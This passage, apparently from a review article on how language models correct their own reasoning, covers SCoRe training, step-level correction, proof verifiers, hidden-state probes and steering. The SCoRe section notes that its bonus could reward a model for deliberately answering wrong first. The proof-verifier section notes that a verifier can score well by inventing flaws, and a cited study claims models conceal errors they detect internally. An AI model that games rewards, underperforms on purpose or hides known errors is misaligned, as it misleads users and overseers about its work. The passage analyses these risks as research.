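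Tsui made a Llama model reconsider far more often by fine-tuning it on only 5,306 traces. Llama's pretraining text probably included many examples of people correcting themselves, so the traces may have strengthened an existing habit instead of teaching a new skill. Fine-tuning on reflective traces can also help in other ways. Kang and colleagues found that it mostly improved first answers. Ye and colleagues' main comparison measures accuracy, so it doesn't separate the benefit of corrections during a solution from the benefit of better planning.

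### Why examples of correction were not enough

Before reasoning models became common, Kumar, Zhuang and colleagues at Google DeepMind tried to train models to correct finished answers (*Training Language Models to Self-Correct via Reinforcement Learning*, 2024). They had Gemini 1.5 Flash solve 500 MATH problems, told it after each one that there might be an error, and asked it to correct any error and rewrite the solution. Accuracy fell from 52.6 to 41.4 percent after the rewrite.

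The team first tried supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to imitate examples. One set of examples showed Gemini correcting a wrong answer. Another paired a wrong answer with a separate right answer to the same problem. The team also tried adding examples in which both answers were right. They then developed SCoRe, a reinforcement learning method. The recovery and harm rates below are calculated from the published results.

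| Training | First attempt | Second attempt | Recovery rate | Harm rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 52.6% | 41.4% | 9.7% | 30.0% |
| Successful revisions | 55.4% | 41.2% | 12.1% | 35.4% |
| The same, plus right answers kept right | 53.6% | 54.0% | 5.6% | 4.1% |
| Pairs of wrong and right answers | 52.4% | 54.2% | 11.3% | 6.9% |
| The same, plus right answers kept right | 55.0% | 55.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
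| SCoRe | 60.0% | 64.4% | 14.5% | 2.3% |

Fine-tuning failed partly because the examples contained the original model's errors, and the model began to make different errors as training changed it. It got better at correcting the recorded answers but worse at correcting its own new ones. Similarly, in code, a model trained on pairs repaired 59.8 percent of another model's faulty programs, up from 47.3 percent, but revising its own programs lowered their accuracy from 56.1 to 54.3 percent.

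The models also tended to repeat their first answers with little or no change. Adding correct answers to the pairs made this worse, and the trained model no longer corrected wrong answers or made correct ones wrong.

Reinforcement learning solves the first problem because the model practises on its own current mistakes, but it doesn't automatically solve the second. When the researchers rewarded only the second attempt, both attempts improved and the gap between them didn't grow. On the training problems, a model can get as much reward by answering correctly the first time and repeating the answer as by correcting a wrong one.

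### How SCoRe rewards correction

SCoRe therefore trains the model in two stages. In the first stage, the model receives a reward for a correct second attempt, but a penalty keeps its first attempts close to those of the original model. Because the model can't raise its reward by much through better first attempts, it has to learn to make useful changes in its second attempt.

In the second stage, both attempts earn 1 if they are right and 0 if they are wrong, and the second also receives a bonus:

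bonus = α × (score of the second attempt − score of the first attempt)

The researchers recommend a multiplier α greater than 1. If α is 2, correcting a wrong answer earns a bonus of 2, and changing a right answer to a wrong one brings a penalty of 2. If both answers are right or both wrong, the bonus is zero. The training program calculates these rewards from an answer key, which the model cannot access when tested.

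This bonus could reward a model for deliberately getting the first answer wrong. Over both attempts, a wrong answer followed by a right one earns 1 + α, while two right answers earn 2, so the wrong first answer pays off if α is greater than 1. This evidently didn't become the model's usual strategy on MATH, where first-attempt accuracy rose to 60.0 percent. An additional penalty for moving too far from the original model may have helped prevent it.

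### What SCoRe improved

On MATH, the model trained with SCoRe was 23 points more accurate on second attempts than the original model. Of this gain, 7.4 points came from better first answers, 14.4 from changing fewer right answers to wrong ones, and only 1.2 from correcting more wrong answers. A user of the original model could also have kept its right answers by not asking for a revision. The trained model still corrected only 29 of its 200 wrong first answers.

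The results for code are better evidence of repair. The researchers trained Gemini 1.0 Pro on one set of programming problems and tested it on a different set, HumanEval, without showing it any test results. Training raised the share of all answers that revision corrected from 7.9 to 15.2 percent, and lowered the share that revision made wrong from 4.9 to 3.0 percent. The recovery rate nearly doubled, from about 17 to 32 percent, while first-attempt accuracy fell from 53.7 to 52.4 percent.

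Reinforcement learning on single answers achieved much of SCoRe's final accuracy on MATH without teaching revision, reaching 61.8 percent on the first attempt. SCoRe's second attempt was 2.6 points better, or 13 problems out of 500, but required a second solution. Leaving out SCoRe's first training stage lowered its final accuracy by 3.0 points, and leaving out the bonus lowered it by 1.8. Differences this small could be due to chance.

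Kumar and colleagues also compared revision with voting, using 32 solutions per problem. Voting among independent attempts raised accuracy by 7.4 points, while writing 16 attempts, revising each once and then voting raised it by 10.5. Revision after this training was therefore more useful than the untrained revision in Mirzaei's experiments, although Kumar and colleagues measured the budget in solutions instead of tokens.

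### Correcting a step as soon as it goes wrong

More recent training methods teach a model to correct itself during a solution without being asked. *Reinforcing Step-level Reasoning for Effective Self-Correction in LLMs* (August 2026) uses preference training, which makes one continuation more likely than another. In the first stage, the model learns to prefer a correct next step to an incorrect one. In the second, its text already contains a wrong step, and it learns to prefer correcting the mistake to building on it. After "4 × 24 = 86", for example, training would favour "That is wrong, 4 × 24 = 96" over "86 − 9 = 77". A variant adds GPT-4o's explanation of the error.

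The researchers tested seven models with 7 to 14 billion parameters. The table shows average gains in percentage points over the original models, calculated from the published results.

| Test | First stage only | Both stages | Both stages, with explanations |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | 0.9 | 1.1 | 1.4 |
| GSM8K | 0.3 | 0.7 | 0.9 |
| Chinese university entrance exam | 3.0 | 3.8 | 4.0 |
| University science courses | 1.3 | 3.8 | 4.2 |

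Correction training added at most half a point on MATH. The larger gain on university science was measured on only 272 problems. The second stage also gave the models more training, which may account for part of both gains. All seven models practised on the same recorded errors, so the mismatch that Kumar and colleagues found may have limited the benefit.

Writing more corrections didn't make models more accurate. In a comparison using Llama-3.1-8B, two earlier methods led the model to flag 49.9 and 54.6 percent of its incorrect steps, but its MATH accuracy fell from 50.4 percent to 48.5 and 48.7 percent. With the two new methods, the model flagged 33.2 and 35.9 percent of its incorrect steps, and its accuracy rose to 51.0 and 51.7 percent. The model may have corrected more selectively, or its first steps may have been better.

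The researchers define the study's "self-correction rate" as the share of correct solutions among those that contain self-correction, but discuss it as a measure of how often models correct themselves. Neither measures how many initially wrong answers the model repairs, as a share of all initially wrong answers, so the rate doesn't settle the question.

### Training models to check their own proofs

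Training a model to write proofs requires a way to judge the argument, because a correct final answer isn't enough. *DeepSeekMath-V2* (2025) describes a model that learned to write and check proofs. Its developers first trained a verifier to find flaws. Because a verifier can score well by inventing problems, they added a second check, called meta-verification, to test whether the flaws were real. The proof writer was then rewarded for finding and fixing problems in its own work before submitting it.

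As the proof writer improved, its proofs became harder to check. The developers used more computation to check these proofs repeatedly and label them automatically, then trained the verifier on the labeled proofs. They report strong performance on competition mathematics and conclude that models can develop a meaningful ability to evaluate their own reasoning. Huang and Yang's system, by contrast, relied only on prompts.

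Training for self-verification rewards repair more directly than R1-Zero's training did. But the same training also improves proof writing, so better finished proofs could come from better first drafts rather than from repair. If the verifier consistently misses some kind of flaw, further training with automatic labels may also teach both the verifier and the proof writer to accept it.

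## Signals of reflection inside the model

When a model doesn't correct a wrong answer, its internal computation may contain no signal of the mistake, or it may contain one that never affects what the model writes. In prompted revision, a cue such as "Wait" might lead the model to act on an existing signal, but without one the cue can only make the model try again, with no way to tell which answers to keep.

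### Hidden states, probes and steering

Researchers also call a token's activations at one layer its hidden state. These numbers reflect the earlier text as well as the token itself. In the egg problem, every layer has a hidden state for the last digit of the wrong answer, 77. To look for a signal of error, researchers save such states from many solutions, label each solution right or wrong, and train a small classifier on them, called a probe. The simplest kind multiplies the numbers h by weights w, adds them up with a constant b, and turns the sum into a probability:

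probability of an error = 1 / (1 + exp(−(w · h + b)))

The usual score for a probe is its AUROC, the chance that it rates a randomly chosen wrong answer as more likely to be wrong than a randomly chosen right one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. A high score shows that the hidden states contain information that predicts errors, but not that the model uses it. The probe may also be detecting something that tends to accompany errors, such as the difficulty of the question, rather than the errors themselves.

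Steering tests whether changing a model's hidden states changes its behaviour. Tsui used it to make models treat their own errors more like a user's errors. Here the direction v is usually the average difference between the hidden states in two situations, such as the start of a reflective step and the start of an ordinary one. While the model runs, steering replaces the hidden state h with h + αv, where α sets the strength and a negative α reverses the direction. If steering makes a model reflect more, the direction has a causal effect on reflection, but it may also change the length or style of the text.

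### Predicting whether an answer is right

Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Models Know When They're Right*, trained probes on six open reasoning models. They split each trace where a phrase such as "wait" opened a new line of reasoning, and had another model extract and grade the answer in each part. The probes used the last layer's hidden state at the end of each part to predict whether its answer was correct. For R1-Llama-8B, a Llama model that DeepSeek trained on R1's traces, the AUROC was 0.80 to 0.84 on three sets of mathematics problems and 0.67 on logic puzzles. A probe trained on the mathematics set GSM8K scored only 0.56 on the logic puzzles, so it had not learned a general signal of correctness.

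Zhang and colleagues then stopped the model's reasoning on MATH problems at the first answer that the probe rated more than 85 percent likely to be right. This saved about 24 percent of the tokens and lowered accuracy only from 88.6 to 88.2 percent. A threshold of 90 percent saved 19 percent without lowering accuracy. Stopping every trace after the same number of answers was about 5 points less accurate than using the probe, for a similar number of tokens. They conclude that the model has information about correctness but doesn't use it efficiently. However, a probe that could only tell easy questions from hard ones would also beat a fixed number of answers, because it would stop early on the easy questions and let the model continue on the hard ones.

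Probes worked much worse on an ordinary Llama-3.1-8B, which suggests that training on long traces strengthens the signal. But the ordinary model gave only one answer per problem, so its probe had about a sixth as many training examples.

Yuan, Su and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden Error Awareness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, argue that models detect their errors internally while expressing confidence in their wrong solutions. For Qwen2.5-3B, a probe applied at the end of each solution detected errors with an AUROC of 0.95 on 200 new problems. When asked to rate its confidence out of 5, the model gave its wrong solutions 4.55 on average and its right ones 4.87. The AUROC was lower, between 0.72 and 0.85, for the four other models with a separate test set.

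After only the first step of a solution, a probe of the model's hidden state scored 0.79, while a classifier given only the words in that step scored 0.59. Yuan and colleagues take the gap as evidence that the model conceals what it knows. But the hidden state also contains information about the question, which the classifier was not given, so much of the probe's advantage may come from detecting hard questions.

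To control for difficulty, the researchers compared right and wrong solutions to the same problem. Wrong solutions got clearly higher error scores in three ordinary models, but barely higher ones in Qwen2.5-14B. In the only reasoning model they tested, a 7-billion-parameter model distilled from R1, right solutions scored higher, but the comparison covered just 14 problems and the difference was not significant. That model's AUROC of 0.85 may therefore mostly reflect problem difficulty.

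### Errors in simple sums

The clearest case of a model writing a wrong answer while its hidden states point to the right one comes from arithmetic. In *Probing for Arithmetic Errors in Language Models*, Sun, Stolfo and Sachan (2025) gave Gemma 2 2B three-digit additions such as 327 + 471 and trained probes at the equals sign, just before the answer. In the later layers, one probe predicted the first digit the model was about to write, and another predicted the first digit of the correct sum, each with over 90 percent accuracy. The model got half of the sums wrong, so the second probe must have predicted the correct first digit for roughly 80 percent or more of those.

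Both numbers were already easy to decode at layer 5, but the sum became decodable only much later, which suggests that the probe was not doing the addition itself. Sun and colleagues suggest that the model holds a partial, noisy version of the correct sum and sometimes fails to turn it into output. *Attention Deficits in Language Models* (2026) reports a similar gap in a task with about 50 possible values. When the model gave the wrong value, a probe on its last layer recovered the right one 73.9 percent of the time.

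A model may miss an error in a sum it can do because of the order of its computations. Bertolazzi, Mondorf and colleagues (2025), in *The Validation Gap*, had four small models judge solutions such as "5 + 8 = 16. Thus, Jane has 16 apples." The judgement depended heavily on components in the lower and middle layers that compare the numbers in the text. In this example, the two 16s match. The models computed the correct sum mainly in higher layers, too late to be used in that comparison. When the researchers added activations from higher layers to lower ones, the models became much better at detecting errors.

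Rechecking in writing might have the same effect. Once a model has written "5 + 8 = 13", the correct sum is part of its input, and the lower layers can compare it with the 16. This is a conjecture, since Bertolazzi and colleagues studied verdicts, not revisions.

### What comes before a "Wait"

Yan and colleagues looked for what makes a model start reflecting. They used keywords to label steps as reflection, but these labels were rough. Another language model, labelling the same steps, marked 64.8 percent of the steps the keywords had marked, and the keywords caught 59.0 percent of the steps that model marked. The researchers computed a reflection direction from the first token of each step and got a similar direction with the other model's labels, so the labelling errors probably matter little here.

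In R1-Llama-8B, entropy averaged 0.73 in the step before a reflective one and 0.60 in the step before an ordinary one. The two groups overlapped so much that, in a random pair with one step from each, the step before reflection would have the higher entropy only about 61 percent of the time. Activations along the reflection direction also helped predict whether the final answer was right, with an AUROC of 0.85 for R1-Qwen-14B and 0.77 for R1-Llama-8B, but only 0.56 for QwQ-32B. Yan and colleagues conclude that uncertainty triggers reflection, but the association between entropy and reflection is modest, and harder questions could produce it by raising both.

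In *Reasoning-Finetuning Repurposes Latent Representations in Base Models*, Ward, Lin and colleagues (2025) looked at hidden states about 8 to 13 tokens before a model changed course. They ran the same traces through R1-Llama-8B and its base model, and computed similar directions from the two models' hidden states. Adding the base model's direction to the reasoning model made it write "wait" and "hmm" more often, but neither direction had this effect on the base model. Reasoning training therefore seems to have attached a new behaviour to something the base model already represented.

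It is unclear what that something is. The direction was active in many places where no backtracking followed. Random noise also made the model write "Wait" more often, though the direction had a larger effect. The study covers one pair of models, and it counts words rather than corrections.

Zhu, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *From Emergence to Control*, also found some reflection before reasoning training. The base model Qwen2.5-1.5B reflected in 0.6 percent of its MATH-500 solutions. When it continued a reasoning model's trace from just before a "wait", it reflected in 18.6 percent of cases. Some of that increase may come from imitating the trace's style, but the base model's hidden states also differed depending on whether reflection followed.

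### Turning reflection down

Yan and colleagues also subtracted their direction at the start of each new step to suppress reflection. The table shows results for the strongest setting, averaged over ten runs.

| Model | Test | Accuracy | Change in reasoning tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Llama-8B | GSM8K | 90.1% → 88.3% | −48.5% |
| R1-Llama-8B | MATH-500 | 86.0% → 82.1% | −31.6% |
| R1-Qwen-14B | GSM8K | 95.2% → 95.1% | −43.2% |
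| R1-Qwen-14B | MATH-500 | 91.4% → 89.2% | −32.2% |
| QwQ-32B | GSM8K | 96.5% → 96.4% | −32.4% |
| QwQ-32B | MATH-500 | 93.1% → 92.7% | −20.9% |

The paper's headline result, 43.2 percent fewer tokens with accuracy preserved, comes from R1-Qwen-14B on GSM8K. On MATH-500, the same setting raised that model's error rate by a quarter. R1-Llama-8B lost 7.7 points on high school computer science questions, while QwQ-32B lost almost no accuracy on any test. Steering towards more reflection improved accuracy little. R1-Llama-8B, for example, gained 0.2 points on GSM8K while using more than twice as many tokens.

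The steering removed much more than reflection. Reflective steps made up 23.2 percent of R1-Llama-8B's tokens on GSM8K, so more than half of the 48.5 percent saving must have come from other steps. In two smaller models, steps without reflective keywords accounted for 43 and 48 percent of the saved tokens. Some of those steps may have been reflection that the keywords missed. Still, the lost accuracy can't be attributed only to the removal of reflection, and the saved tokens don't measure how much reflection was redundant.

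### A direction linked to correction

Phan and colleagues searched for a signal of correction instead of reflection. GPT-5 wrote the start of a reasoning trace that ended in a wrong sum, and four open reasoning models continued it. In one problem, Janet's ducks lay 16 eggs, she uses 3 and then another 4, and she sells the rest for $2 each. The planted error is 3 + 4 = 6, and the trace concludes that she earns $20. In its final response, the model reworks the problem, writes that 3 + 4 is 7, and gives the correct answer, $18. The three R1 models gave a correct final response after a wrong trace on 55 to 77 percent of GSM8K problems. Qwen3-4B did so on 20 percent and corrected the error within the trace on 43 percent.

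The researchers attribute these recoveries to a hidden ability to detect errors. A simpler explanation is that the models solve the problem again in the final response and get an easy sum right the second time. The researchers tried to rule this out by hiding the question, and the R1 models still recovered in 41 to 67 percent of cases. But the trace repeats the numbers from the question, so the models could redo the sum without seeing the question itself.

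Such recoveries were rare when the model had made the error itself. On GSM8K, the final response corrected only about 5 to 11 percent of these traces, a range calculated from the published shares.

Phan and colleagues found what they call the critique vector by comparing hidden states in final responses that had recovered from a planted error with those in ordinary correct responses. A separate probe distinguished recovered from unrecovered responses with an AUROC of 0.89 to 0.99 on GSM8K. This result is weak evidence of error detection, because the hidden states came from the final responses, which contained correct sums when the model had recovered and wrong ones when it had not.

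Steering gives better evidence. Adding the vector raised Qwen3-4B's accuracy after planted errors from 77 to nearly 90 percent, and subtracting it lowered accuracy to just over 50 percent. Appending "Wait" also helped, and combining it with the vector worked better than "Wait" alone. On ProcessBench, where models look for the first error in a solution, if there is one, the vector raised overall accuracy by 1.8 to 2.5 points in all four models, so it did not simply make them reject every solution.

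On ordinary problems, the vector raised accuracy in seven of sixteen combinations of model and test, lowered it in two and left it unchanged in seven. The largest gain on a big test set was from 57.7 to 62.9 percent, for Qwen3-4B on GSM8K. That gain is doubtful because the paper elsewhere reports 96 percent for the same model on the same test without steering.

### Whether a cue can make use of the signal

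Sun and colleagues used their probe to flag steps that were probably wrong, then prompted Gemma to redo only those. This corrected up to 11 percent of the wrong steps without introducing errors into correct ones.

Yuan and colleagues had less success with whole solutions. Asking Qwen2.5-3B and 7B to revise every solution lowered accuracy by 3 points. When an oracle limited revision to wrong solutions, accuracy rose by only 1 point, because the models fixed only about 3 percent of the errors. At least one of three fresh attempts by the 3B model was right on 73 percent of the problems, compared with about 60 percent for a single attempt. Even a perfect error signal would therefore have done little for revision with this prompt, and starting over would have worked better.

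The researchers also steered the models away from the direction their probe associated with errors, which changed accuracy by between −6 and +4 points. They conclude that the signal is "diagnostic, not causal". That may be true of their probe's direction, since the direction that best predicts errors doesn't have to affect later computation. But the result doesn't rule out causal effects from other directions, and the critique vector did change how often models recovered.

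In *Unveiling the Latent Directions of Reflection in Large Language Models*, Chang, Lee and Wu (2025) compared steering with written cues on GSM8K solutions containing planted errors. The table shows average accuracy for three cues of each kind. They call the middle condition "intrinsic" reflection because it includes no instruction to reconsider.

| Text added after the error | Qwen2.5-3B | Gemma 3 4B |
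|---|---|---|
| "Answer", "Result" or "Output" | 5.1% | 14.7% |
| A neutral symbol or end marker | 29.6% | 33.6% |
| "Wait", "Alternatively" or "Check" | 39.8% | 60.3% |

Steering changed accuracy in the expected direction, but it increased reflection less than the written cues did. Suppressing reflection by steering was also easier than inducing it. The scoring may exaggerate the differences in the table because it counted a response as correct if the right number appeared anywhere in the text, which favours longer responses.

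Chang and colleagues then searched the vocabulary for other words that shifted the hidden states similarly. One was "Then", which expresses no doubt. Qwen scored 46.2 percent with "Then" and 36.0 percent with "Wait". A cue may therefore help Qwen mainly by making it continue the calculation, rather than by bringing out a judgment it had already made.

The case for an unused error signal is strongest for small ordinary models doing arithmetic. It is weaker for reasoning models, because the probes may partly detect difficult questions rather than errors. The low scores on logic puzzles and for QwQ-32B don't rule out a signal, since another layer or a better probe might reveal one. All these methods require access to a model's hidden states, and the largest model tested had 72 billion parameters, so the studies provide no direct evidence about the strongest proprietary models.
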